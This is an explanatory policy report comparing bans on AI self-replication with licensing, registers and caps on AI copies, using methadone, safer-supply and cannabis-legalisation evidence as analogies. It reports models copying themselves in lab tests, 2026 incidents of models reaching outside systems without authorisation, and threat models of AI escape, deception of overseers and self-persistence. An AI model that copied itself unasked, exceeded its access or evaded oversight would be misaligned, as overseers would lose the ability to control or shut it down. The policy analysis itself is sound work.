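# Licensing and registering AI copies instead of banning AI replication

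## AI copying, bans on it and the licensing alternative

AI replication means making more working copies of an artificial intelligence system. A trained AI model is essentially a file of learned numbers, called its weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Training the first copy may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but making another takes only storage and computer time. "AI copy" can mean either a running instance of a model or a runnable duplicate of its weights. The difference matters for any rule that counts copies, since a duplicate may sit idle on a disk while a company runs thousands of instances of the same model.

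Since 2024, scientists and campaign groups have called for a ban on AI systems that copy themselves. They worry that nobody could reliably switch off a system that can set up working copies on machines its operators do not know about. The alternative is a licensed channel, which would allow copying under conditions such as registration, audit and a cap on numbers. Any copy made or run outside the channel would be illicit. Governments have taken a similar approach to opioids, cannabis and gambling, as the music and film industries did with streaming. No country has tried the full scheme for AI. It is unclear whether a licensed channel would draw copying away from illicit channels, or make replication ordinary and increase the total amount of copying.

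### Four kinds of copying

Most AI copying is routine. When more people use a chatbot, the company behind it starts more instances of the model, and shuts them down when demand falls. The customers never hold the weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Governance Challenges Part 2* describes closed-source deployment as an arrangement in which users reach the model only through a front end, such as a chat window, and cannot examine, alter or copy it.

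AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, also start copies. An agent may split a large job among several sub-agents that it launches, often instances of the same model. Software decides to start each copy, but within a task that a person set and usually on that person's account.

People can also copy open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer has no reliable way to count the copies or recall them.

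Self-replication differs from all of these because the system sets up a working copy of itself without a person carrying out the steps. It has to access its own weights, find a machine with enough capacity, transfer the file there, install the supporting software and start the new instance. A user might order this, but campaigners are alarmed by replication that nobody ordered. Models have already copied themselves in laboratory tests.

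| Kind of copying | Who decides on the copy | Would a ban on unapproved self-copying cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A provider starts more instances | The provider's staff, or scaling software they configured | No |
| An agent creates sub-agents | The agent, within a task a person set | Only if the person's original instruction does not count as approval |
| A person downloads open weights | The person | No, though a ban on systems *capable* of self-copying could prevent the release |
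| A system copies itself unasked | The system | Yes |

A ban on unapproved AI copying is hard to apply to sub-agents. A company that tells an agent to finish a project by Friday, without mentioning copies, may be content for the agent to start forty of them. If the law treats the instruction as approval, it allows a lot of machine-initiated copying. Otherwise, the ban covers ordinary commercial software.

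### What the proposed bans would forbid

The most influential wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, says developers should not build a system that can duplicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that trained its own successor would also breach it. The signatories say developers should show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross this red line. Under a later IDAIS statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers should demonstrate this to domestic authorities.

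In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and its partners presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the opening of the United Nations General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and leave the choice of lines to diplomats and scientists. The call does not mention replication, but in the accompanying questions and answers the organisers give one example of a line that could win broad consent, a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". They add that they endorse no specific line.

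In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposes national regulators with the power to prohibit dangerous capabilities, including "unauthorised replication". The regulators would issue separate licences for training runs above 10^25 computing operations, for large data centres and cloud providers, and for applications built on a licensed model. They would automatically approve applications that add no significant capability. Although the proposal names replication as a dangerous capability, its detailed list of prohibitions has no separate entry for it. The nearest item is "environmental breakout", a system's escape from its designated surroundings, under which the regulator could forbid even authorised access to outside systems. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* also pairs prohibitions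 with a licensing system for advanced AI development.

Some versions of the ban are stricter. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a council on the future of AI offer the rule that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". They classify it as a limit on behaviour, which applies whether or not the system is acting on a human request. They stress that listing a rule does not mean advocating it as regulation, and elsewhere in the article they write of "unauthorized" self-replication, which implies that copying with permission could be allowed. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, Van Beek (2025) asked the Trump administration for a moratorium on future systems that could escape human control, including those that can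 replicate themselves.

On the campaign's website, the organisers of the Global Call define red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their example about replication does not fit that definition, because it would permit replication with authorisation. IDAIS, the Global Call's example and ControlAI's brief all describe something closer to a rule about consent. The dispute between a ban and a licence is therefore partly about how people give permission, and the calls for a ban mostly leave open who may approve copies, how many and for how long. A user who clicks "allow" and a ministry that grants a five-year licence for a million instances have both given explicit human approval. IDAIS's wording is slightly narrower because it adds the word "assistance", so a person would have to take part in the copying as well as consent to it.

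The Future Society, a partner in the Global Call, convened 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, its paper on the meeting, reports that participants counted a system's attempts to self-replicate among the unacceptable risks, but expected governments and companies to claim that superficial human oversight satisfied a rule, with national security as the excuse. The red lines they then discussed for loss of control dealt more with the means of escape than with copying itself. One would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them and to large financial or cloud services.

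Agreement about consent would still leave part of the dispute unresolved. The wording from IDAIS, the Global Call and Van Beek concerns what a system is *able* to do, whereas a copying licence governs what somebody does. Taken literally, a capability rule would forbid a model that could copy itself even if it never had. The rule's scope depends largely on how a regulator reads "able". A skilled model whose weights are held behind strong security, on a machine it cannot control, is arguably not able to copy itself, and on that reading a developer could comply by improving security. If the rule instead prohibits the skill itself, it would ban many capable agents, and licensing individual copies would not make them compliant.

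### The law in December 2026

No law in force in early December 2026 appears to forbid self-replication as such. The campaigners behind the *Appel mondial* site have more reason than most to cite one, but their list of existing AI red lines, grouped by legal standing, includes replication only under scientific consensus, citing the IDAIS statement. Their examples of binding law are the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the European Union's AI Act, which bans particular applications. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, mention models making copies of themselves as a possible systemic risk but do not prohibit it.

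California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of the most advanced AI models, focus on harm and disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their definitions with those in a draft federal bill. Under the state laws, a catastrophic risk involves death, serious injury or property damage from a single incident, and reportable safety incidents include a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls. By these definitions, a self-copying model would come under the laws when harm or deception accompanied the copying. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among regulators on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The commitments leading companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit are looser. The companies pledged to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable,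 but each chooses its own. Some list self-replication in their frameworks as a source of loss of control.

Pending bills do not fill the gap. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British parliament that ControlAI had drawn up. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes his warning that superintelligent AI would be capable of "replicating itself", but ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, never mentions replication. The draft would outlaw superintelligence and automated AI research and restrict four "precursor" skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A minister could add replication to that list by regulation. The penalties do cover copies, since a court that convicts a developer of building superintelligence must order the forfeiture of the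 weights and of every copy and backup. Private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support this one.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 3 September 2026 to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. He cited incidents that summer in which, MeriTalk reported, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems without authorisation. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, give subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of dangerous capabilities. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Two other bills do name self-replication, as a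 subject of study. One, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require the Secretary of Energy to analyse it in a report to Congress. The other, the Office of Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, would fund research into detecting and preventing it.

### The licensing alternative

Harm reduction is policy that aims to lower the damage an activity does, whether or not the activity declines. Needle exchanges, for example, give clean syringes to people who inject drugs so that fewer of them catch HIV, without requiring them to stop. A harm-reduction policy for AI copying would likewise accept that copying will go on and try to make it safer.

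The first element of a licensing scheme is a register of instances. Each running copy above some level of capability would have an entry with an identifier and the name of the operator responsible for it. Proposals differ on what to register, however. IDAIS, for example, asks for registration of models and large training runs. A government with that kind of register could know every model in the country without knowing how many copies of each were running.

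Outside auditors would check that the register is accurate. They would compare an operator's records of what it copied, where the copies ran and when it shut them down with independent evidence, such as how much computing power the operator bought.

The remaining element is a cap, a legal limit on either the number of copies or how fast they may multiply. A cap on speed gives regulators time to react but does not by itself keep the number of copies low. An operator with 1,000 instances and permission to double them once a month could lawfully have about four million after a year.

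Supporters of licensing predict that users will switch from illicit copies to licensed ones. A business that needs two hundred instances of a capable model has little reason to run stolen or stripped-down copies if it can get licensed ones with technical support and no fear of prosecution. They expect illicit suppliers to lose customers and the remaining unregistered copies to become easier to notice.

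Opponents predict that licensing will cause expansion, meaning copying that would not otherwise have happened. They expect firms that would have obeyed a ban to start copying once it is legal. As replication comes to look respectable, companies would build products that depend on it, giving them the money and motive to lobby for a higher cap. Some licensed copies may also pass into illicit use. This leakage is the equivalent of diversion in drug policy.

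Both effects can happen at once, and the argument is over their relative size. But the analogy with consumer markets has a gap that favours opponents of licensing. Legal copies can replace illegal ones only when someone wants copies and chooses where to get them, as people who download open weights and companies that run agents do. A system that copies itself unasked isn't choosing between suppliers, so a cheaper legal supply gives it no reason to stop. Licensing could reduce this kind of copying only indirectly, for instance if operators moved their agents into supervised settings where escape is harder. Any evidence of substitution from drugs or music is therefore much more relevant to human demand for copies than to systems that copy themselves unasked.

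### The case for an outright ban

A ban has the advantage of being a clear rule. Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum suggest that a good red line covers behaviour that people can define and measure, that is obviously unacceptable and that the rule treats the same way everywhere. They concede that some candidates fit these criteria badly. For example, whether a chatbot has given effective advice on weapons depends on what the user already knew. They do not list self-replication among the poor fits, and it does seem possible to determine whether a system has produced a working duplicate of itself. Borderline cases are less clear. A commenter on the launch post of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* objected that a ban might cover evolutionary algorithms, programs that breed and select many variants of a solution and have self-replicating parts. Another replied that such replication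 stays contained, unlike a program spreading across the internet. That is true, but the law would then also have to define "contained".

Breaches should also be easier to detect under a ban, because any self-copying an inspector finds is an offence. Under a licence, the inspector must also check whether the copy is registered, whether the entry is genuine and whether the operator has exceeded its cap, and an illicit copy can be hard to pick out among legal ones that look the same. The ban's advantage is smaller than this suggests, because data centres would be full of lawful copies under either policy. None of the proposals would stop providers from starting ordinary instances.

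Licensing is hardest to defend against the objection that the harm from AI copying may be irreversible. A government that legalises cannabis and dislikes the result can raise the tax or close the shops. It may be unable to correct its mistake with AI systems that spread themselves and resist removal. Experts convened by The Future Society warned that the chance to intervene could quickly vanish once a system can deceive its overseers or secure its own persistence. Harm reduction usually relies on trial and correction, which works poorly when a single error may be permanent.

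Even so, irreversibility favours whichever policy produces fewer runaway copies, and a ban that people evade can't be assumed to do that. Supporters of red lines cite arms control treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, but a commenter on the launch post pointed out its weak verification and the Soviet Union's breach of it. An organiser replied that an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would already help tremendously. It might, but a file of model weights is much easier to hide than a chemical stockpile.

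### Counting the harm

To compare the two policies, one needs a way to add up the damage from legal and illicit copies together. Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter supplied one for drugs in *Drug War Heresies* (2001). They treated total harm as the amount of use multiplied by the average harm of each use, and pointed out that a policy can lower one factor while raising the other. A safer drug that many more people take may do more damage overall. With two channels, the same reasoning gives a sum:

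total harm = (illicit copies × average harm per illicit copy) + (legal copies × average harm per legal copy)

In an example with invented figures, a ban leaves 10,000 illicit copies in operation, each doing 10 units of harm, for a total of 100,000. A licence cuts the illicit copies to 4,000, which lowers their harm to 40,000 units, but it also adds legal copies that do 0.5 units each. The harm from 120,000 legal copies would cancel out that 60,000-unit reduction, so the licence lowers total harm if there are fewer legal copies than that and raises it if there are more.

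| Policy and outcome | Illicit copies | Legal copies | Illicit share of all copies | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 100,000 |
| Licence, little expansion | 4,000 | 20,000 | 17% | 50,000 |
| Licence, break-even | 4,000 | 120,000 | 3% | 100,000 |
| Licence, large expansion | 4,000 | 400,000 | 1% | 240,000 |

The illicit share of copies is a poor measure of success here because it falls in every row and is lowest where total harm is greatest. Under a licensing policy, 99 per cent of copies could be legal even though total harm had more than doubled. The number of illicit copies has to fall as well. If licensing raised that number, by normalising copying or by putting more weights within reach of thieves, any number of harmless legal copies would not offset the added harm.

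The result is also sensitive to leakage. Suppose 5 per cent of legal copies pass into illicit use, adding to the 4,000 illicit copies already there, and each leaked copy does 10 units of harm. The average harm per legally made copy rises from 0.5 to 0.975, and the break-even point drops from 120,000 copies to about 61,500.

The calculation leaves out benefits. People start legal copies to write software, answer patients' questions and run experiments. If each copy does work worth 2 units, on the same scale that measures the harm, then every additional legal copy is a net gain of 1.5 units and the ceiling of 120,000 no longer applies. An opponent can fairly reply that most ordinary instances would remain legal under a ban, so only the work of copies the ban would have prevented should count in the licence's favour. There is no agreed figure for the value of that work.

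Rare catastrophes are a deeper problem because an average hides them. An average of ten units of harm per illicit copy could mean that each copy commits ten units' worth of fraud, or that almost every copy is harmless and one in a million causes a disaster of 10 million units. With 10,000 copies, the fraud adds up to 100,000 units of harm, while the disaster has about a 1% chance of happening but would do a hundred times as much harm.

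Legal copies may carry a similar hidden risk. If each legal copy causes 0.5 units of visible harm and also has a one-in-ten-million chance of setting off that disaster, its average harm is 1.5 units, and the break-even point falls to 40,000. Auditors would be unlikely to discover this risk from experience, because the chance of even one disaster among 100,000 such copies is about 1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the disaster's harm can be quantified, and it is unclear what number to use for an event from which no recovery is possible.

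## Methadone clinics and prescribed opioids

Methadone maintenance replaces an illicit opioid, such as heroin, with regular doses of a legal one, methadone, which a clinic provides under medical supervision. Patients remain dependent on an opioid, but they know what they are taking and no longer have to buy it from a dealer.

The method dates from 1965, when the internist Vincent Dole and the psychiatrist Marie Nyswander published results for 22 men in New York who had been addicted to heroin for a median of 9.5 years. Oral methadone relieved the men's craving and raised their tolerance so much that an average street dose of heroin had little effect on them. Dole and Nyswander also reported progress with jobs, schooling and family life, which they credited to the supporting social services as well as the drug. The study was small, and the median follow-up was only three months.

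Kleber recounts in *Methadone Maintenance 4 Decades Later* that American clinics once legally provided heroin or morphine to addicted patients, and that all of them had closed by 1923. Heroin and morphine wear off within hours, but methadone prevents withdrawal for 24 to 36 hours, so a patient can come in once a day and swallow the full dose in front of a nurse.

### How a clinic controls the supply

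In the United States, Part 8 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs methadone clinics. eCFR's *Opioid Treatment Program certification* requires each clinic to hold a valid federal certificate, and eCFR's *Federal Opioid Use Disorder treatment standards* sets the rules certified clinics must follow. A clinic may admit only people who meet the diagnostic criteria for moderate to severe opioid use disorder. Patients may normally use only one clinic, so staff must make a good-faith effort to find out whether a new patient is enrolled elsewhere. Methadone must be in an oral form that is hard to inject, and the first day's total should not usually exceed 50 milligrams. Clinics must test patients for drugs at random at least eight times a year and keep a written plan for preventing diversion.

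All patients may take doses home for days when the clinic is closed. A practitioner decides whether to allow more, after considering factors such as the patient's attendance, other drug use, any recent diversion and whether the medicine will be safe at home. The limit is a 7-day supply during the first two weeks of treatment, 14 days from day 15 and 28 days from day 31. Clinics label the containers with their name, address and telephone number, which helps identify stolen or diverted doses.

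These limits are much looser than they used to be. In 2008, according to Kleber, patients had to wait two years before they could take home a month's supply. SAMHSA, the federal agency responsible for the programmes, relaxed the rules in March and April 2020 because of the pandemic. *Medications for the Treatment of Opioid Use Disorder* (Federal Register, 2024) made the change permanent, and time in treatment alone no longer determines how much a patient can take home.

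### What happens to patients

The best evidence that methadone replaces a good deal of heroin use comes from randomised trials. The Cochrane review *Methadone maintenance therapy versus no opioid replacement therapy for opioid dependence* (Mattick, Breen and colleagues, 2009) pooled 11 trials with 1,969 participants. The comparison groups received a placebo, detoxification, drug-free rehabilitation or a place on a waiting list. In the newer trials, about 68 per cent of methadone patients stayed in treatment, against 15 per cent of the comparison groups. Urine or hair tests found heroin or morphine in about 46 per cent of methadone patients and 70 per cent of the comparison groups.

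The review found no clear effect on crime or deaths. The best estimates were a 61 per cent reduction in criminal activity and a 52 per cent reduction in mortality, but the confidence intervals for both included an increase. The four trials that reported deaths were too small to settle the effect on mortality, because they had only 576 participants between them and fewer than 2 per cent died even in the comparison groups.

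Cohort studies, which follow large numbers of patients without assigning them to a treatment, provide firmer evidence on deaths. *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) combined 19 cohorts that included 122,885 people treated with methadone. For every 1,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), 11.3 people died while on methadone and 36.1 while off it. The difference was proportionally larger for overdose deaths, with 2.6 on methadone and 12.7 off it.

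People may leave treatment when their lives are already going badly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of methadone. In six of the cohorts, adjusting for differences such as age and severity of drug use left the advantage of treatment the same or larger. That is reassuring, though the adjustments can't account for every difference.

A larger review, *Association of opioid agonist treatment with all-cause mortality* (Santo, Clark and colleagues, 2021), reached a similar result. It examined 15 trials, as well as 36 cohort studies covering almost 750,000 people. People on methadone or buprenorphine, a similar medicine, died less than half as often as people who were not, according to the Carlat Report's summary, *Opioid agonist treatment and decreased mortality*. Potts, who also summarised the review, notes that the death rate was six times higher in the four weeks after patients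 stopped treatment than during it, and twice as high from then on. The first weeks on methadone are risky too. In the cohorts that Sordo and colleagues could analyse over time, the annual death rate fell from 37.4 to 6.4 per 1,000 during the first four weeks.

Even a treatment this effective may leave most of the illicit market in place. Kleber estimated that in 2008 about 260,000 Americans were receiving methadone, fewer than a tenth of those addicted to heroin or prescription opioids. Deaths can also rise while treatment is available. *Cohort Profile*, which describes a database of linked Scottish health records, reports that drug-related deaths among people with a history of such treatment rose from 6.4 per 1,000 person-years in 2011–12 to 21.5 in 2019–20. Their risk was on average 70 per cent lower during treatment than outside it, but it rose both in and out of treatment.

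### Supervised doses and leakage

Methadone can kill, especially people who have no tolerance to opioids. In the 1990s it was implicated in as many British drug deaths as heroin was. British patients usually took their methadone away with them, and a 1995 national survey of pharmacists found no supervised consumption anywhere in England. Over the next decade pharmacists increasingly watched patients swallow their doses, first in Scotland and later in England.

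Strang, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of supervision of methadone consumption on deaths related to methadone overdose*, used this difference in timing to study the effect. They divided the number of methadone deaths by the amount prescribed, counting 60 milligrams as a daily dose. These are their figures for deaths in which methadone was the only drug involved:

| Country | When supervision spread | Deaths per million daily doses, 1993–96 | 1997–2000 | 2005–08 |
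|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 1995–2000 | 19.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| England | 1999–2005 | 27.1 | 24.8 | 5.8 |

The death rate fell in each country as supervision spread there, which makes a coincidence less likely. Strang and colleagues looked for other explanations but found no sustained heroin shortage and no fall in the number of heroin users, and the size of prescribed doses changed too slowly to account for the drop. However, the index counts everyone killed by methadone, whether or not it was prescribed to them. Supervision may have kept patients from taking several days' doses at once and also kept the drug from other people, and the two effects cannot be separated using these figures.

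Total deaths fell much less than deaths per dose, because doctors were prescribing far more methadone. Prescribing per head rose 18-fold in Scotland and sevenfold in England between 1993 and 2008. In both countries, methadone deaths peaked in the late 1990s and then fell, but had begun to rise again by 2008. Straight Statistics' *How better methadone prescribing has saved more than 2,500 lives* estimates that safer prescribing prevented more than 2,600 deaths between 2001 and 2008. This estimate presumably assumes that the larger volume would otherwise have caused deaths at the old rate per dose.

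The expansion of methadone also did not visibly shrink the illicit market. Strang and colleagues report that every indicator of heroin's availability and use in Britain rose steadily over the same years, including deaths from heroin overdose. The increase might have been larger without methadone, but their study was not designed to test that.

The United States moved in the opposite direction in 2020, when it relaxed its rules on take-home methadone. *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Methadone-Involved Overdose Deaths* found that monthly deaths involving methadone jumped by about 46 among white men and 28 among white women in April 2020. Deaths among white men then resumed their decline from this higher level at about the same pace as before. Take-home doses may have caused some of the jump, but the pandemic began at the same time and disrupted much else in drug users' lives.

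Strict supervision also has drawbacks, since a daily trip to the clinic makes it hard to hold a job and puts some people off treatment. Kleber cites an Institute of Medicine review that criticised American policy for putting too much emphasis on protecting society from methadone and too little on the harms of addiction that methadone could reduce. Kleber thought rules could also be too lenient.

### New heroin users in Zurich

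Critics of methadone have long argued that a legal supply makes drug use look acceptable and attracts new users, and opponents of licensed AI copying now raise the same objection. Switzerland is a useful place to test this because it adopted harm reduction early and kept detailed treatment records. Carlos Nordt and Rudolf Stohler used those records in *Incidence of heroin use in Zurich, Switzerland* (2006) to estimate how many people began using heroin regularly each year. Their sample was 7,256 patients, or 76 per cent of those treated in the canton between 1991 and March 2005, according to Swissinfo's *Heroin loses its attraction*.

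The number of new heroin users rose from about 80 in 1975 to 850 in 1990, then fell to 150 in 2002, according to figures quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Decline in Incidence of Heroin Use*. Nordt told Swiss radio that people had come to see heroin use as an illness for a doctor to treat. Swissinfo reported that heroin had gained an image as a "loser drug".

It is less clear whether methadone caused the decline. Zurich introduced low-threshold treatment, which is easy to enter and makes few demands of patients, in 1991. *Low-threshold methadone treatment, heroin price, police activity and incidence of heroin use* (Nordt and Stohler, 2009) shows that the number of new users had already peaked by then. It also found no close relationship between new use and either street prices or police activity. The 2006 paper, as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Heroin-Assisted Treatment and Decline in Problematic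 Heroin Use*, offers other explanations. Heroin use may have spread through groups of friends until few people willing to try it were left, or younger people may have been deterred by seeing what it did to the generation before them.

The study had no comparison group of similar places without methadone. The rest of Switzerland does not provide one, because Nordt, Landolt and Stohler (2009), in *Estimating incidence trends in regular heroin use in 26 regions of Switzerland*, later found much the same rise and fall in almost every canton. Treatment records also miss users who never seek help. Nordt and his colleagues corrected for this by estimating how long people take to enter treatment and assuming that 4 per cent of users a year die or stop. If recent users had become less willing to seek treatment, the method would exaggerate the decline.

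Zurich is therefore decent evidence that methadone treatment can expand without causing a surge in new heroin use, but weak evidence that it discourages people from starting. The total number of users fell more slowly than the number of new users because few existing users quit.

Switzerland also prescribes heroin to some patients. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, a review of earlier reviews, notes a report of higher mortality on prescribed heroin than on methadone, but there were too few deaths to support a conclusion.

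### Safer supply in British Columbia

British Columbia tried a looser form of legal supply. In March 2020, as drug deaths rose and the pandemic began, the province issued guidance that let doctors and nurse practitioners prescribe alternatives to street drugs. *Factors associated with obtaining prescribed safer supply* describes how a July 2021 policy directive extended this beyond the emergency. A patient could receive up to 14 tablets of hydromorphone, a strong opioid painkiller, and two capsules of slow-release morphine a day. The prescriber decided whether anyone had to watch the patient take them.

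*Prescribed safer supply during dual public health emergencies* explains that "safer supply" was meant to keep people away from a street supply contaminated with fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin. Unlike methadone treatment, it did not have to treat their dependence. Deaths in the province still rose from 2,306 in 2021 to 2,511 in 2023, but the street supply was also becoming more dangerous, so the rise alone does not show that the policy failed.

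Some people who received safer supply credit it with their survival. *If it wasn’t for them, I don’t think I would be here*, a study of participants' experiences during one programme's first year, takes its title from such an account. Personal accounts can't show how many deaths the prescriptions prevented, because they don't compare recipients with similar people who didn't receive them.

Province-wide studies are less favourable. *British Columbia’s Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes* compared British Columbia with other provinces and found that the policy was associated with more opioid-related hospitalisations but no statistically significant increase in deaths. *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* found a further rise in hospitalisations after the province decriminalised possession of small amounts of drugs in January 2023, again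 without a clear change in deaths.

The participants' accounts and the provincial findings can both be true. Patients can describe what the drugs did for them, while province-wide data also include people who bought the patients' tablets and reflect everything else that changed in the province. The drugs may have protected the people who received them and harmed others, but the provincial studies do not establish this. The first study lists diversion as a possible cause of the extra hospitalisations, along with misuse of prescription opioids and a street supply that may have worsened faster than in other provinces. It had no direct data on the street supply.

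The amount of hydromorphone diverted is disputed. Police in London, Ontario, where Canada's first prescribed safer supply clinic operated, held a press conference in July 2024 about a seizure that included diverted tablets. Thomson (2026), in *How London police pushed Canada's first safe supply program back to the streets*, accuses the police of feeding a national panic with exaggerated claims. Concern about diversion led British Columbia's government to announce in February 2025 that patients would have to take their doses under supervision, and it completed the change that December.

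The effect of the change is still unclear. *What Ending Safe Supply Would Change in B.C.* (2026) reports that deaths reached a six-year low in May 2026 while overdoses reached a record high. A new Conservative government has since told ministers to end the programme altogether. Harm-reduction advocates quoted in *Doctors, advocates fear end of safer supply under new B.C. Conservative government* (Joveski, 2026) expect more overdose deaths if the programme ends. The high death rate among patients who have just left methadone treatment partly supports that fear, although hydromorphone patients may fare differently.

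One reason patients sell their hydromorphone tablets is that the drug is weaker than fentanyl and wears off in a few hours. Someone used to fentanyl may get little from it and sell it to buy fentanyl. An adequate dose of methadone, by contrast, holds off withdrawal for a whole day and blunts the effect of heroin. A legal substitute has to satisfy existing demand, or people may sell it to buy the illicit product.

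### What would replace an illicit AI copy?

Whether a licensed AI copy could satisfy existing demand depends on why people want illicit ones. Many users only want a capable model at a low price. An instance hosted by a provider could be a good substitute for them, and is the nearest equivalent to a supervised dose of methadone.

Other users want to run a model on their own machines, perhaps because their data are confidential. They would need the weights themselves, much as a methadone patient needs take-home doses to travel. Leakage would be a far more serious problem than it is with methadone, because a leaked file of weights can be copied any number of times, while a diverted bottle is gone once somebody drinks it. British supervision reduced methadone deaths per dose by about three-quarters or more, but reducing leaks of weights by three-quarters might achieve little if a single leak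 is enough to supply everyone who wants a copy.

A licensed copy that refuses to write malicious software, for instance, will not satisfy criminals who want a model without safeguards, much as hydromorphone may not satisfy a fentanyl user. A licensed copy that complied would be no safer than the illicit version.

Demand for AI copies also lacks a natural limit. A patient on a stable dose of methadone usually wants less heroin, but a company that makes money from 200 licensed instances has a reason to want 400. Zurich's experience offers little reassurance, because methadone treatment may have made heroin use look like an illness, while licensing would probably make copying look like good business. Methadone mainly reduces harm to people who already use opioids, whereas a copying licence could add many new copies.

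Withdrawing a licence could be dangerous too. A company whose business depended on its copies might keep them running in secret after losing permission, just as patients may return to street drugs when a programme closes. Hosted copies would be easier to stop because the provider could cut off access.

Restricted enrolment is the hardest part of the methadone model to reproduce for AI. Clinics limit expansion by admitting only people with a diagnosed disorder, who were already dependent on opioids before treatment. A close equivalent for AI would be an amnesty open only to operators who already run illicit copies and agree to move to supervised hosting. It would create few new copies, but a regulator would struggle to verify who qualified, and some companies might start running illicit copies in order to qualify. A licence open to any company would have no such admission test, so it would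 need another limit on expansion, such as a cap.

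## Legal cannabis in Canada, California and Uruguay

Legal cannabis resembles an open licence for AI copies more closely than methadone does, because any adult can buy it without a diagnosis. One aim of legalisation was to take customers away from drug dealers, and Canada, California and Uruguay pursued that aim in very different ways.

### Three designs

Canada's Cannabis Act came into force in October 2018. The federal government licenses producers, and the provinces decide who may sell to the public. Statistics Canada (2026), in *Canada's cannabis business since legalization*, counted 3,295 cannabis retailers with employees at the end of 2025. Customers have to prove their age but are not registered.

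California's licensed shops also opened in 2018. The state licenses growers and shops and taxes their sales. Cities and counties can add their own taxes. They can also ban shops, so some residents have no legal seller nearby.

Uruguay legalised cannabis in December 2013 under stricter rules. Users must be at least 18 and register with the state, and each may choose only one of three legal routes. Ramírez, Keuroglian and Suárez (2025), who wrote the report on the latest national drug survey, describe the limits:

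| Route | Conditions | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Home growing | Up to six female plants per household | Harvest of 480 grams a year |
| Club | 15 to 45 members, up to 99 plants | 480 grams a year per member |
| Pharmacy | Licensed companies grow the cannabis and the state sets the price | 40 grams a month per buyer |

In Uruguay, pharmacies use a computer system to check every purchase against the buyer's limits. According to Green's *Uruguay’s Legal Cannabis Industry Continues To Erode Unregulated Market*, these include a maximum of 10 grams in any seven days. Uruguay's register and caps make its system the closest of the three to the proposed scheme for AI copies.

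### How large is the illicit share?

Estimates of the illicit share range from 3 to 89 per cent, partly because they count different things.

| Place | What the estimate counts | Illicit share |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024 | Users who name an illegal source | 3% |
| Canada, about 2025 | Cannabis that users obtained over a year | About 22% |
| British Columbia, 2025 | Buyers who get at least some from illicit sellers | About 30% |
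| California, 2024 | Cannabis consumed in the state | About 60% |
| California, 2024 | Cannabis grown in the state | About 89% |
| Uruguay, 2024 | Adult users, by their most frequent source | 49%, with a further 13% unknown |

The lowest Canadian figure comes from Health Canada's annual survey. The Marijuana Herald's *2024 Canadian Cannabis Survey Highlights Shifts in Use, Attitudes, and Access* (2024) reports that 72 per cent of respondents obtained cannabis from legal sources, up from 37 per cent in 2019, while the share naming an illegal source fell from 16 to 3 per cent. The remaining quarter presumably includes people who got it from friends or did not know its source.

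The International Cannabis Policy Study, an annual survey in several countries, measures amounts instead. Canadian users reported that 78 per cent of their cannabis over the past year was legal, according to Business of Cannabis' *Overwhelming Majority (80%) of Canadian Cannabis Now Sourced from Legal Distributors*. The Government of British Columbia's *B.C. Cannabis Legal Market Strategy* (2026) defines illicit buyers more broadly. Someone who buys a single illicit vape in a year counts towards the province's 30 per cent but would probably name a legal shop as their source in the national survey.

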